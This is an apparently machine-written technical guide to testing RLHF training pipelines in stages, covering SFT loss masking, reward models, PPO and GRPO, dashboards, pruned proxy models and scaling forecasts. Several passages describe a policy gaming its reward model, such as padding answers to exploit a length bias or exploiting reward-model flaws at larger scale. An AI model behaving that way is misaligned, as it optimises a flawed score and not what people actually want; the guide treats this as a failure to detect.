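# Testing RLHF pipelines in stages and finding the causes of failed training runs

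## How an RLHF pipeline works and where it can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the kind of responses that people prefer. Developers first train the model to assign a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The resulting base model does not reliably answer questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter on the first stage of the RLHF process, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a base model may continue with further questions about Germany and Italy. Nobody has a formula for a helpful or well-judged answer that could serve as a training target, so developers collect human comparisons between answers, fit a second model to them, and use its scores to train the first.

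An RLHF pipeline has four linked stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modelling, policy optimisation and evaluation. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for policy optimisation. Recipes in 2026 are longer, and developers often train several specialist models and merge them at the end, but the same stages recur.

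### One prompt through the four stages

Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 407*, a small public example, takes a 9-billion-parameter base model through the whole pipeline in about an hour and a half. The test prompt is a question about what matters most when learning a new programming language. The base model answers it, then generates the user's next question and starts answering that too.

SFT trains the model to imitate example responses. A chat template first wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. The training loss is token cross-entropy, the same loss that developers use in pretraining:

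$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example response, $T$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The sum covers only the response, with the prompt tokens masked out, because the aim is to produce answers, not to predict users' questions. In the tutorial, the loss on held-out text falls from about 1.99 to 1.92 in 20 steps, so the typical probability of a correct token rises from about 13.7% to 14.7%. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for policy optimisation and, in the InstructGPT recipe, also for the reward model.

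For reward modelling, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number, and read that number at the last real token of the response. The standard way to train it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

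$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_{\text{chosen}}$ and $r_{\text{rejected}}$ are the scores of the response the person chose and the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The probability and loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither, as Lambert points out. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and rewards from two different reward models are not comparable.

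Thinking Machines use a variant in which the model reads both responses and predicts the letter A or B. Its loss drops from about 7 to 0.7 in 40 steps and reaches 0.55 by step 600. Giving each letter equal probability would produce a loss of 0.69, so for most of the first 40 steps the model is probably learning just to output one of the two letters. The much smaller drop afterwards shows it learning human preferences.

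In policy optimisation, the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning updates. It writes its own responses to prompts (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is reward minus a penalty for drift:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

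The first term is the average reward $r(x,y)$ over prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and responses $y$ from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the team chooses $\beta$ to set the strength of the penalty. In practice the software estimates the divergence by averaging $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. According to Lambert, over-optimised models produce repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of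 special characters.

The objective does not say how to change the weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind the early RLHF systems, starts from an advantage $A_t$ for each token, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. A value model, a further network that predicts future reward, supplies the expectation. PPO then maximises a clipped surrogate:

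$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The average is over sampled tokens. The probability ratio $\rho_t$ is the current policy's probability for a token divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the older version of the policy that generated it. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so PPO uses each batch for several gradient steps. After the first step, the data come from a slightly outdated model, and the ratio corrects for that. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.1 to 0.2. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with positive advantage has already become 1.5 times as likely, the clipped term is smaller, so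 the minimum selects it and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still undo the increase.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipped ratio but drops the value model. It calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the mean and spread of rewards for other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, has neither a value model nor clipping. It weights the log-probability of each token by the reward minus a baseline, such as the batch average.

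Evaluation scores the optimised policy using benchmarks, human raters or a judge model. In the tutorial, the policy's win rate climbs from about 45% to 70% in 40 steps and levels off near 98% in a longer run. But the judge is the same preference model that supplied the reward during training, so the 98% win rate shows that the optimisation worked but doesn't show whether people would like the answers.

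Much recent evidence about policy optimisation comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as an answer check or a unit test replaces the reward model. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that the loop is otherwise the same, though many teams training reasoning models turn off the KL penalty. Findings about sampling, probability ratios and weight updates should mostly apply to RLHF, but findings about reward errors need more caution because a unit test and a learned model of human preferences fail in different ways. Some recipes combine verifiable rewards with preference reward models, as DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, does in its last training stage.

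### The system under the formulas

Several large models have to run together to compute these formulas. *G-Core* (2025), which describes a training system for RLHF, splits each step into four phases. First the policy generates responses, and then the reward model scores them. Next the policy and the reference model compute the log-probability of every token in those responses, while the value model, if there is one, predicts rewards. Finally the software computes the loss and updates the policy and the value model. The reward and reference models stay frozen.

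Generation and training need different software: a rollout engine such as vLLM or SGLang to produce text fast, and a trainer such as FSDP, Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed to compute gradients and update weights. The policy therefore exists in two places, and after each update the system has to copy the new weights from the trainer to the rollout engine, as *Jet-RL* (2026) describes. With the same weights, the two programs should give the same token the same probability, but in practice the probabilities often differ slightly.

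The copying works in one of two ways. In a synchronous system, the phases take turns, often on the same devices. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) says mainstream RLHF frameworks work this way because sharing devices reduces data movement. The system then rearranges the weights from one program's layout to the other's, which is called resharding. In an asynchronous system, the rollout engine has its own devices and keeps generating while the trainer works. According to *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025), such engines pull new weights over the network. The hardware sits idle less, but some rollouts are stale, meaning they come from older weights than the ones being updated.

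Memory is a constant constraint. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert calculates that the weights of a policy with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each take about 14 GB. PPO's four models together take about 56 GB, before counting gradients, intermediate results or the optimiser's state. Developers save memory and time by storing numbers in fewer bits. Each number format divides its bits between an exponent, which sets the range of values, and a fraction, which sets the precision.

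| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but is less precise, so 1.003 rounds to 1. FP16 is eight times more precise than BF16 near 1, but large values overflow and very small ones round to zero. FP8 takes half the storage of either. A trainer usually mixes formats, for example multiplying matrices in BF16 while keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32. Lambert's sample code converts the model's outputs to FP32 before taking log-probabilities, because the probability ratio depends on small differences between log-probabilities.

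Large models also need many devices. Data parallelism gives each device different examples and averages the gradients. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across devices, and pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different devices. With FSDP, each device stores only a slice of the weights and gathers the rest of a layer's weights when it computes that layer. None of these methods would change the result in exact arithmetic, but in finite precision the order of additions affects rounding, so splitting a sum differently can change the result slightly.

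### What the dashboard shows

During policy optimisation, engineers watch a few curves. The ranges below come from Lambert's lecture, where he calls them illustrative and warns that thresholds vary with the model, task and algorithm.

| Signal | What it measures | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Average score of the rollouts in a batch | Steady rise | Spikes, oscillation or a plateau |
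| KL | Drift of the policy from the reference model | Slow rise from 0 to between 2 and 5 | Above 10, or flat at 0 |
| Entropy | How widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens | Slow fall | Crash to 0 |
| Response length | Tokens per rollout | Stable or slightly rising | Unbroken rise |
| Clip fraction | Share of tokens that the PPO clip affects | 5–30% | 0%, or above 50% |

Most dashboards also show the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient across all the weights. No single value is healthy for every run, so engineers compare the norm with its recent values and look for sudden jumps.

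These curves need interpreting. For example, the table lists a clip fraction of zero as unhealthy, but the same lecture explains that zero is correct for a run that takes a single gradient step on each batch, because the ratios are exactly 1 and clipping never starts. Zero can also come from a bug in which the code treats stored log-probabilities as current ones, which holds the ratio near 1. An engineer can only interpret a zero by knowing how the run was meant to work. The reward curve shows the reward model's scores, which can keep rising while the answers get worse. Lambert advises checking held-out benchmarks and reading samples alongside the curve.

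### Three kinds of cause

When a run goes wrong, the cause may lie in the method, in the code or in the machinery that runs the code.

A failure has an algorithmic cause if it would occur even if the system implemented the intended method exactly. For example, when a reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, the policy learns to pad its answers, and the run produces a worse model even though the code is correct.

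An implementation error is code that computes something other than the intended method. A common case involves padding, the filler that software adds to short responses so that all rows in a batch have equal length. The code should attach the reward to the last token the policy wrote, but it attaches it to the last position in the row, which is filler when the response is short. Lambert lists this among his silent bugs, where training runs without an error message but the model learns the wrong thing. He considers such bugs harder to deal with than errors in the mathematics.

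An infrastructure fault is a failure in the numerics, weight transfer, distributed execution or hardware that the training method runs on. For example, the rollout engine and the trainer may compute different probabilities for the same token because they round differently, even though they hold the same weights and both run a valid version of the model. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) treats this mismatch as a confounder in studying failed runs, because bad hyperparameters or a badly specified reward can produce the same collapse in the reward curve.

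## Testing in stages and on small models

Staged validation means testing a pipeline in parts before starting the full run. Teams add one pipeline stage at a time, checking the SFT model before optimising it and the reward model before relying on its scores. They also test on progressively larger models, from one that trains in minutes to the one they intend to release. Each step changes little, so a failed test has few possible causes.

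### A ladder of tests

The table lists five tests, roughly in order of the resources they need, which together cover most of what needs testing. It is based on engineering reasoning, not on experiments that counted how many bugs each test catches.

| Test | What the team runs | What a pass rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | One function, on inputs small enough to work out by hand | Errors in that function on those inputs | How the functions fit together |
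| Overfitting a few examples | Training on perhaps eight examples until the loss is near zero | Gradients that never reach the weights; a learning rate stuck at zero | Training on the wrong tokens, which a model can memorise just as well |
| Toy reward | Policy optimisation with a simple rule in place of the reward model | A reversed sign; new weights that never reach the rollout engine | Small numerical errors; faults in the real reward |
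| Full pipeline on a small model | All four stages in sequence | Stages that use incompatible file formats or tokenisers | Anything that depends on size |
| Short run at target size | A few dozen steps of the real job | Running out of memory at the start; immediate crashes in multi-device code | Anything that takes longer to appear |

A component test can check GRPO's advantage calculation on four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages should be 1, −1, −1 and 1. Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, returns ±0.87. That variant is legitimate, but the team should know which version its code uses.

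A toy reward needs a known optimum. Suppose each response earns 1 if it is shorter than 50 tokens and 0 otherwise, and the starting model writes some responses of each kind. A working loop should push the average reward close to 1. A reversed sign pushes it towards 0, and if new weights never reach the rollout engine, the average stays where it started. Passing this test is poor evidence against subtle faults, because an easy reward gives such a strong signal that training can succeed despite a fair amount of numerical error.

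### Gates

A gate is a condition, set in advance, that a run must meet before the team moves to the next stage or a larger model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives specific gates for an example project, an agent that operates a web browser, built on a 9-billion-parameter model over four weeks. The book is one practitioner's account of training with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs.

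In week one the team converts recorded sessions of Anthropic's Claude into training examples and runs SFT. It moves on only if the model, generating freely, writes tool calls that software can parse. The test uses free generation because the SFT loss scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, so a model with a low loss can still go wrong after its own first mistake. Week two uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The team continues only if more of the agent's steps pass an automatic guardrail than before. Week three uses GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. Task success in a sandbox must be rising, and entropy must not have collapsed. In week four, one real request must run from start to finish in the software that will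 serve the model.

Verma's reason for this order is that the later methods have nothing to refine if the SFT model cannot write a valid tool call. That seems right, but the week-three gate is loose. It doesn't define "rising" with a number, and noise alone makes a curve rise about half the time.

The book's conditions for promoting a finished checkpoint are tighter. The model must outscore its base by more than the variation between random seeds, with both scored by the same script on at least 500 held-out examples. Rewards must still vary within groups of responses. KL must stay below a ceiling taken from the team's own stable runs, and no more than about 5% of outputs may be unparseable. Low entropy blocks promotion only when reward variance has also collapsed and the held-out score has stopped changing, because some of Verma's runs kept improving on held-out tests after entropy fell.

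Even with 500 examples, a 3-point gain could easily be chance. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for each score and about 3.2 for the difference between two independent scores. Scoring both models on the same questions usually reduces the standard error of the difference. Verma also insists that teams set the thresholds before the run, and calls choosing them afterwards "a reward hack on yourself". The numbers suit Verma's own models and tasks, so another team would need to calibrate its own.

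### Reproducing a large model's fault on a smaller one

The ladder uses small models as stand-ins for large ones, an idea from pretraining. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two precedents. µTransfer, from 2021, lets developers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a much larger one. In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced training instabilities of large models in small ones and tested remedies there with less compute. Small models are harder to use as stand-ins in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data. A weaker model therefore trains on different text, even with the same prompts and code.

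Wang and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Huawei, looked for a smaller stand-in that keeps the original model's structure. They worked with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each MoE layer and uses 8 per token. The method removes most of the experts and leaves everything else in place.

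To choose which ones to keep, it runs sample text through the full model and records which experts the router picks, how heavily it weights them and what inputs they receive. It then measures how far apart every two experts in a layer are, in three ways. The router distance $D_r$ compares the router's weight vectors for the two experts. The context distance $D_f$ compares the average inputs the router sends them. The co-activation distance $D_c$ depends on how often the router picks both for the same token:

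$$D_c(i,j) = 1 - \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\, n_j}}$$

Here $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of tokens for which the router picks expert $i$ and expert $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number for which it picks both. If each expert handles 100 tokens and they share 50, the distance is 0.5. A weighted sum combines the three measures, after rescaling:

$$D = \alpha_r D_r + \alpha_c D_c + \alpha_f D_f, \qquad \alpha_r + \alpha_c + \alpha_f = 1$$

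The method uses the router distance instead of the context distance for experts that rarely receive any of the sample text. K-medoids clustering then sorts the experts into as many groups as the proxy will have experts. The method keeps the most-used expert from each group and copies its weights and its part of the router without averaging or retraining. Experts that the router often uses together count as close, so the method may keep only one of two that did complementary work.

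The proxy keeps 16 of the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V3.2. A training step on the original takes 512 NPUs (Huawei's AI chips) about 50 minutes, or 426.7 NPU-hours. A step on the proxy takes 64 NPUs about 12 minutes, or 12.8 NPU-hours, which is 33.3 times less.

Suppose a fault appears at step 100. Reaching that step once takes 42,670 NPU-hours and three and a half days on the original model, compared with 1,280 NPU-hours and 20 hours on the proxy. Debugging usually takes several attempts. Five attempts on the original would use 213,350 NPU-hours, while five on the proxy, plus one run of the original to confirm the fix, would use 49,070. The proxy therefore reduces NPU-hours about fourfold over the whole debugging process, compared with 33-fold for a single run, if the fault appears at about the same step in both models.

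The proxies are much weaker than the full models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B falls from 93.5% to 86.0% with 64 experts and to 48.0% with 48. DeepSeek-V3.2 falls from 95.0% to 58.5% with 16 experts chosen using the three distances. Choosing the 16 at random gives only 3.0%, but keeping the 16 most used gives 53.0%, which is 5.5 points below the result with the three distances.

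Wang and colleagues tested whether a proxy shows the same faults as the original model. They first compared healthy runs of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with runs of 64-expert and 32-expert proxies. Reward and KL rose in all three, and the 64-expert proxy tracked the original's reward more closely. They then injected two faults into the original and a 48-expert proxy, using GSM8K as the training task. The first fault lowered the precision of a scaling factor that the rollout engine uses to compute log-probabilities. In both models, the gap between the rollout engine's and the trainer's log-probabilities shifted and KL increased, though by different amounts. The second fault switched off policy updates while the rest of the pipeline kept running, and the reward largely stopped improving in both models.

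The study counts a fault as reproduced if the curves show the same type of anomaly, move in the same direction and follow a similar trend over time, which is an easy standard to meet. The second test disabled updates, which would stall any model, so it could hardly have failed. The precision test is better, but a proxy made of only the busiest experts also passed it, so the result doesn't show that the elaborate selection helps to reproduce faults. A third proxy, made by merging experts, could not train stably. Neither fault is in the router, although preserving routing was a main purpose of the design. The precision test used the 48-expert proxy built from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reduces compute per step from 0.573 to 0.255 NPU-hours. The 33-fold saving was for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was pruned far more heavily.

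A pruned proxy therefore seems useful for reproducing a fault the team has already seen on the large model. A clean run on the proxy is weak evidence that the large model will run without faults.

### Predicting how a larger run will turn out

Teams also use small runs to forecast results. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with GRPO on more than 50,000 maths problems with verifiable rewards. Their test loss $L$ is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong. They fitted

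$$\log L(N, X) = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $X$ is the compute or the data used in training. The slope $k$ measures how fast the model learns. With $k = 0.1$, for example, doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 7%. Larger models have steeper slopes, but with diminishing returns: $k$ approaches a limit $K_{\max}$ and reaches half of it when $N = N_0$.

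The formula, fitted on models up to 32 billion parameters, closely predicted the slope of the 72-billion model, with $R^2$ above 0.99. The same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. This is the best evidence here that behaviour carries over between sizes, but it covers only dense models, one algorithm and mathematics. The formula also describes how the slope depends on size but does not predict the height of the curve, $E(N)$, so a team can estimate how fast a larger model should improve but not where it will start.

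Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, asked a different question: if the model stays the same size, can the early part of a run predict the rest? Their setting was again maths with verifiable rewards. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out problems after compute $C$:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

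$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the run achieves half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

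The curve also explains why short comparisons can pick the wrong method. In an invented example, two recipes both start at 0.20, with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half of its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half of its gain. The first leads by 0.40 to 0.36 after 2,000 GPU-hours but trails by 0.49 to 0.56 after 20,000. Khatri and colleagues found real methods that looked better on a small compute budget but did worse on a large one.

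They increased compute in stages. They first compared design choices at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices became unstable beyond that point, and trained the stable ones for longer. They then removed one component at a time from the combined recipe in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting a curve to the first half of each run and using it to predict the second. They started the full 100,000 GPU-hour run only after that. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is longer than many teams' entire test runs, out of their fits because including them made the fits less stable.

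How far such a curve can be reliably extrapolated depends on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in maths but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. According to the same paper, the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most teams' compute budgets. A run that stops well before the plateau gives little information about the ceiling.

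Preference data has had less attention, but Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026; not the Wang or the Verma above) cover it in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*. They studied how to divide a fixed number of annotated examples between SFT and the later preference or reward stage, on maths, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. They mostly used DPO, with GRPO as a check.

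They looked for every split that scores within a tolerance, such as 5%, of the best one, because the single best split transferred inconsistently between model sizes. Their procedure trains the smallest model in a family with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the budget allocated to SFT, finds the range of acceptable splits and chooses its midpoint. On models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split met a 5% tolerance on the larger model in 94.3% of cases and a 10% tolerance in 97.1%.

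Those rates should be compared with chance. At 10% tolerance, the acceptable range covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits on most tasks, so a split chosen at random would often have passed too. The more useful finding may be that the split doesn't matter much. The experiments also cover only models of up to 14 billion parameters, use training data that match the test task, and train only small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights.

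The ranking of methods on a small model can change on a larger one. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms in one codebase at four model sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, scored 38.7% on GSM8K, the worst of the main methods. SFT scored 54.4%, and a form of GRPO led with 58.0%. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8% and SFT last with 76.4%, so a team that chose its method using the smaller model would have rejected the one that worked best on the larger model.

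The reversal is less dramatic than it looks. Li did not run GRPO, the leader at the small size, at 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion runs also used LoRA while the 1.5-billion runs did not, although a check at 3 billion found little difference between the two. Most importantly, the scoring was strict about answer format. Li reports that SimPO's strict score was 4.9 points above its score under lenient answer extraction, while SFT lost 3.9 points to badly formatted answers. Lenient scoring would therefore give SimPO about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%, which removes almost the whole gap. The change with size seems to have come largely from how well each method taught the model to format its answers.

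Li also found that the random seed was silently failing to reach the PyTorch component that orders the training data, so runs with different seeds were identical and the measured variation was zero. After the fix, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points at 3 billion parameters. This matters for any gate based on variation between seeds, and identical results from different seeds should prompt a check that the seed is being used.

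The curve fits support forecasting within one model family, one method and one kind of task. The evidence for using a small model to rank methods is much weaker. Almost none of this evidence comes from RLHF that optimises a policy against a learned reward model, so the forecasts are only a rough guide for teams doing that.

### Failures that small models miss

A small test cannot reveal faults in parts of the system it doesn't use. A small dense model, for example, has no router, so it cannot reproduce a routing failure. Verma reports that on MoE models about 10% of experts can change after a single policy update, and that probability ratios may then explode within 50 steps. A small MoE model or a pruned proxy at least includes the routing code.

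A test on a small model can also miss faults in the code that spreads a model over several devices. A model with half a billion parameters fits on one device, so the code that splits matrices or gathers slices of weights may never run. A team can test this code by splitting the small model in every way the large job will use, though this makes the test slower. Even the DeepSeek-V3.2 proxy runs on 64 NPUs instead of 512, so it might not reproduce a fault that depends on the original layout.

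Tests also tend to cap response length to save time, but small errors can build up more over long responses. If the rollout engine and the trainer disagree by 0.1% on each token's probability, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of 1.22 after 200 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens. This is a worst case, because real errors partly cancel and many methods work token by token or average over the response. Still, a test with short responses would not reveal this buildup. Khatri and colleagues ran most experiments with a limit of 12,288 thinking tokens, then checked that their predictions held at 32,768.

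Other failures appear only after many steps. In one kind of collapse in Verma's catalogue, training is stable for about 80 steps and then collapses by step 200, while the learning rate stays at its peak and entropy falls. A memory leak in one version of PyTorch ended runs between steps 200 and 500, and checkpoints that nobody deleted filled a disk at around step 80. A 50-step trial at full size would end before any of these failures occurred. Some show signs earlier, such as peak memory that climbs at every step long before the crash, so engineers should check the trend as well as whether the run finished.

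Size can also change what the model learns. Tan and colleagues found that training on maths made their larger models worse at logic puzzles, which tests on the small ones would not have predicted. For RLHF, the bigger worry is that the policy will exploit its reward model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that shrinking every component in proportion does not preserve the conditions under which this happens. A small policy may be too weak to find a flaw that a larger one exploits.

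### Failures that small models invent

A small model can also fail in ways that the large one would not, probably most often because the task is too hard for it. If every response to a prompt earns zero, the rewards don't differ, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. The reward curve then stays flat, as it would with a serious bug.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and samples $G$ responses, the chance that all of them earn the same reward is

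$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight responses, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets no signal from 92% of its groups. At 30% success, that share falls to about 6%. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that is too easy is just as bad as one that is too hard. Verma puts the useful range at roughly 20% to 80% success. At either end of that range, about 17% of groups carry no signal.

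Pruning can change how much training signal a model gets from the same data. If all GSM8K problems were equally hard, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 93.5% accuracy, would get no signal from 58% of its groups of eight answers. Its pruned 48-expert proxy, with 48.0% accuracy, would get no signal from less than 1%. The proxy has more to learn, so its reward curve may climb faster than the original's even when both systems work correctly.

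A reward that requires a strict answer format can mislead in the same way, by making a model look far less capable than it is. In Li's experiments, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% when the scorer accepted other formats. Before changing the algorithm or searching for a bug, a team can measure the starting model's success rate and read some of the responses that scored zero. If the task is too hard, an easier set of problems is a fairer test of the code.

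## Testing supervised fine-tuning

An SFT run can train on the wrong tokens, use the wrong format or lose most of its gradients, and the loss will usually still fall smoothly. This is because the faulty code also computes the loss, and gradient descent lowers that loss even when it isn't the one the team intended. The team also has no correct value to compare the curve with, because the loss depends on the model, the tokeniser and the text.

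Useful tests compare the run with a result the team can get independently, such as a mask an engineer has inspected, or the output when the same example is processed alone or the same batch is split differently. All of these tests can run on a small model.

### Which tokens the loss covers

SFT code usually excludes the prompt from the loss with a mask, a list with 1 for each token to train on and 0 for the rest. In an agent's transcript, the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer get 1, while the system prompt, user messages and tool results get 0. If tool results get 1 by mistake, the model learns to write search results and web pages itself, and may later invent a result instead of calling the tool. The loss can still be low despite this mistake, because web pages contain a lot of repetitive markup that is easy to predict.

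The code should confirm that the mask has one entry per token and that at least one entry is 1. An engineer should then decode the tokens marked 1 in a few examples and read them. The text should be the whole response and nothing else.

The alignment between the model's outputs and the targets also needs to be checked. The output at each position predicts the next token, so the code has to shift the targets by one place, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains. Without the shift, the model learns to copy the token it has just read, which is so easy that the loss drops towards zero.

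The right loss mask depends on the training recipe. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), one variant of the model trains on every assistant turn in a conversation. The other, which writes out its reasoning first, trains only on the final turn, and the developers create as many as five examples from each long conversation so that earlier turns also serve as targets.

TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, has an option that limits the loss to the assistant's turns, but turning it on doesn't guarantee a correct mask. The option finds those turns through markers in the chat template, and the template supplied with Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, has no such markers. The Qwen team declined patches that would have added them because it thinks masking belongs in the training framework. Some versions of TRL stop with an error when the markers are missing. Others return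 a mask of all zeros, and the run continues with no tokens to train on. The average loss is then zero divided by zero, which an engineer would probably notice in the raw values, but some logging code filters out undefined values and leaves a normal-looking curve. Adding the markers to the template fixes the fault, and the check for at least one 1 in the mask would have stopped the run at the start.

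### Templates and stopping

Text should have the same format in training and sampling, down to single spaces. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI summarisation pipeline in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Each prompt ends with "TL;DR:" and no space, and the summary starts with a space. Many tokenisers join a space to the word that follows it, so moving the space to the end of the prompt during sampling would produce different tokens from those used in training.

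To test the template, a team can pass one conversation through both the training code and the sampling software and compare the token IDs one by one. It can then apply Verma's first gate, which requires the model to produce parseable tool calls when it generates freely.

The choice of template seems to matter less than using it consistently. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, compares five templates on an early data mixture and reports average scores between 51.6 and 53.0. The best template ended assistant messages with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token instead of a new line, but the developers rejected it to keep generation consistent with later stages of their pipeline.

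The EOS token marks where the sampling software should stop. Many developers also use it as the padding token, which can prevent the model from learning to produce it, because the code that masks padding also masks the real EOS token at the end of the response. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often keeps writing past the end of its summary. They use a separate padding token, and their final models learned to stop.

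This fault barely changes the loss, because in a response of 1,000 tokens the missing EOS token would have been one term in an average of 1,000. The team can check for it directly by counting the EOS tokens with a mask value of 1. There should be one per response if the recipe ends each response that way. The team can then sample with a generous length limit and measure how many responses end before reaching it.

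*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a similar gap in pretraining. EOS tokens appeared in a base model's context, but the model was never trained to predict them. On a set of reasoning questions, it often gave the correct answer and then continued with unrelated text, which interfered with extracting the answer for scoring.

### Packed examples

Padding wastes compute, so many teams pack several short examples into one long sequence. Mellum2's developers pack to 131,072 tokens and drop any example that doesn't fit whole. Truncating it would remove the end of its response and the EOS token.

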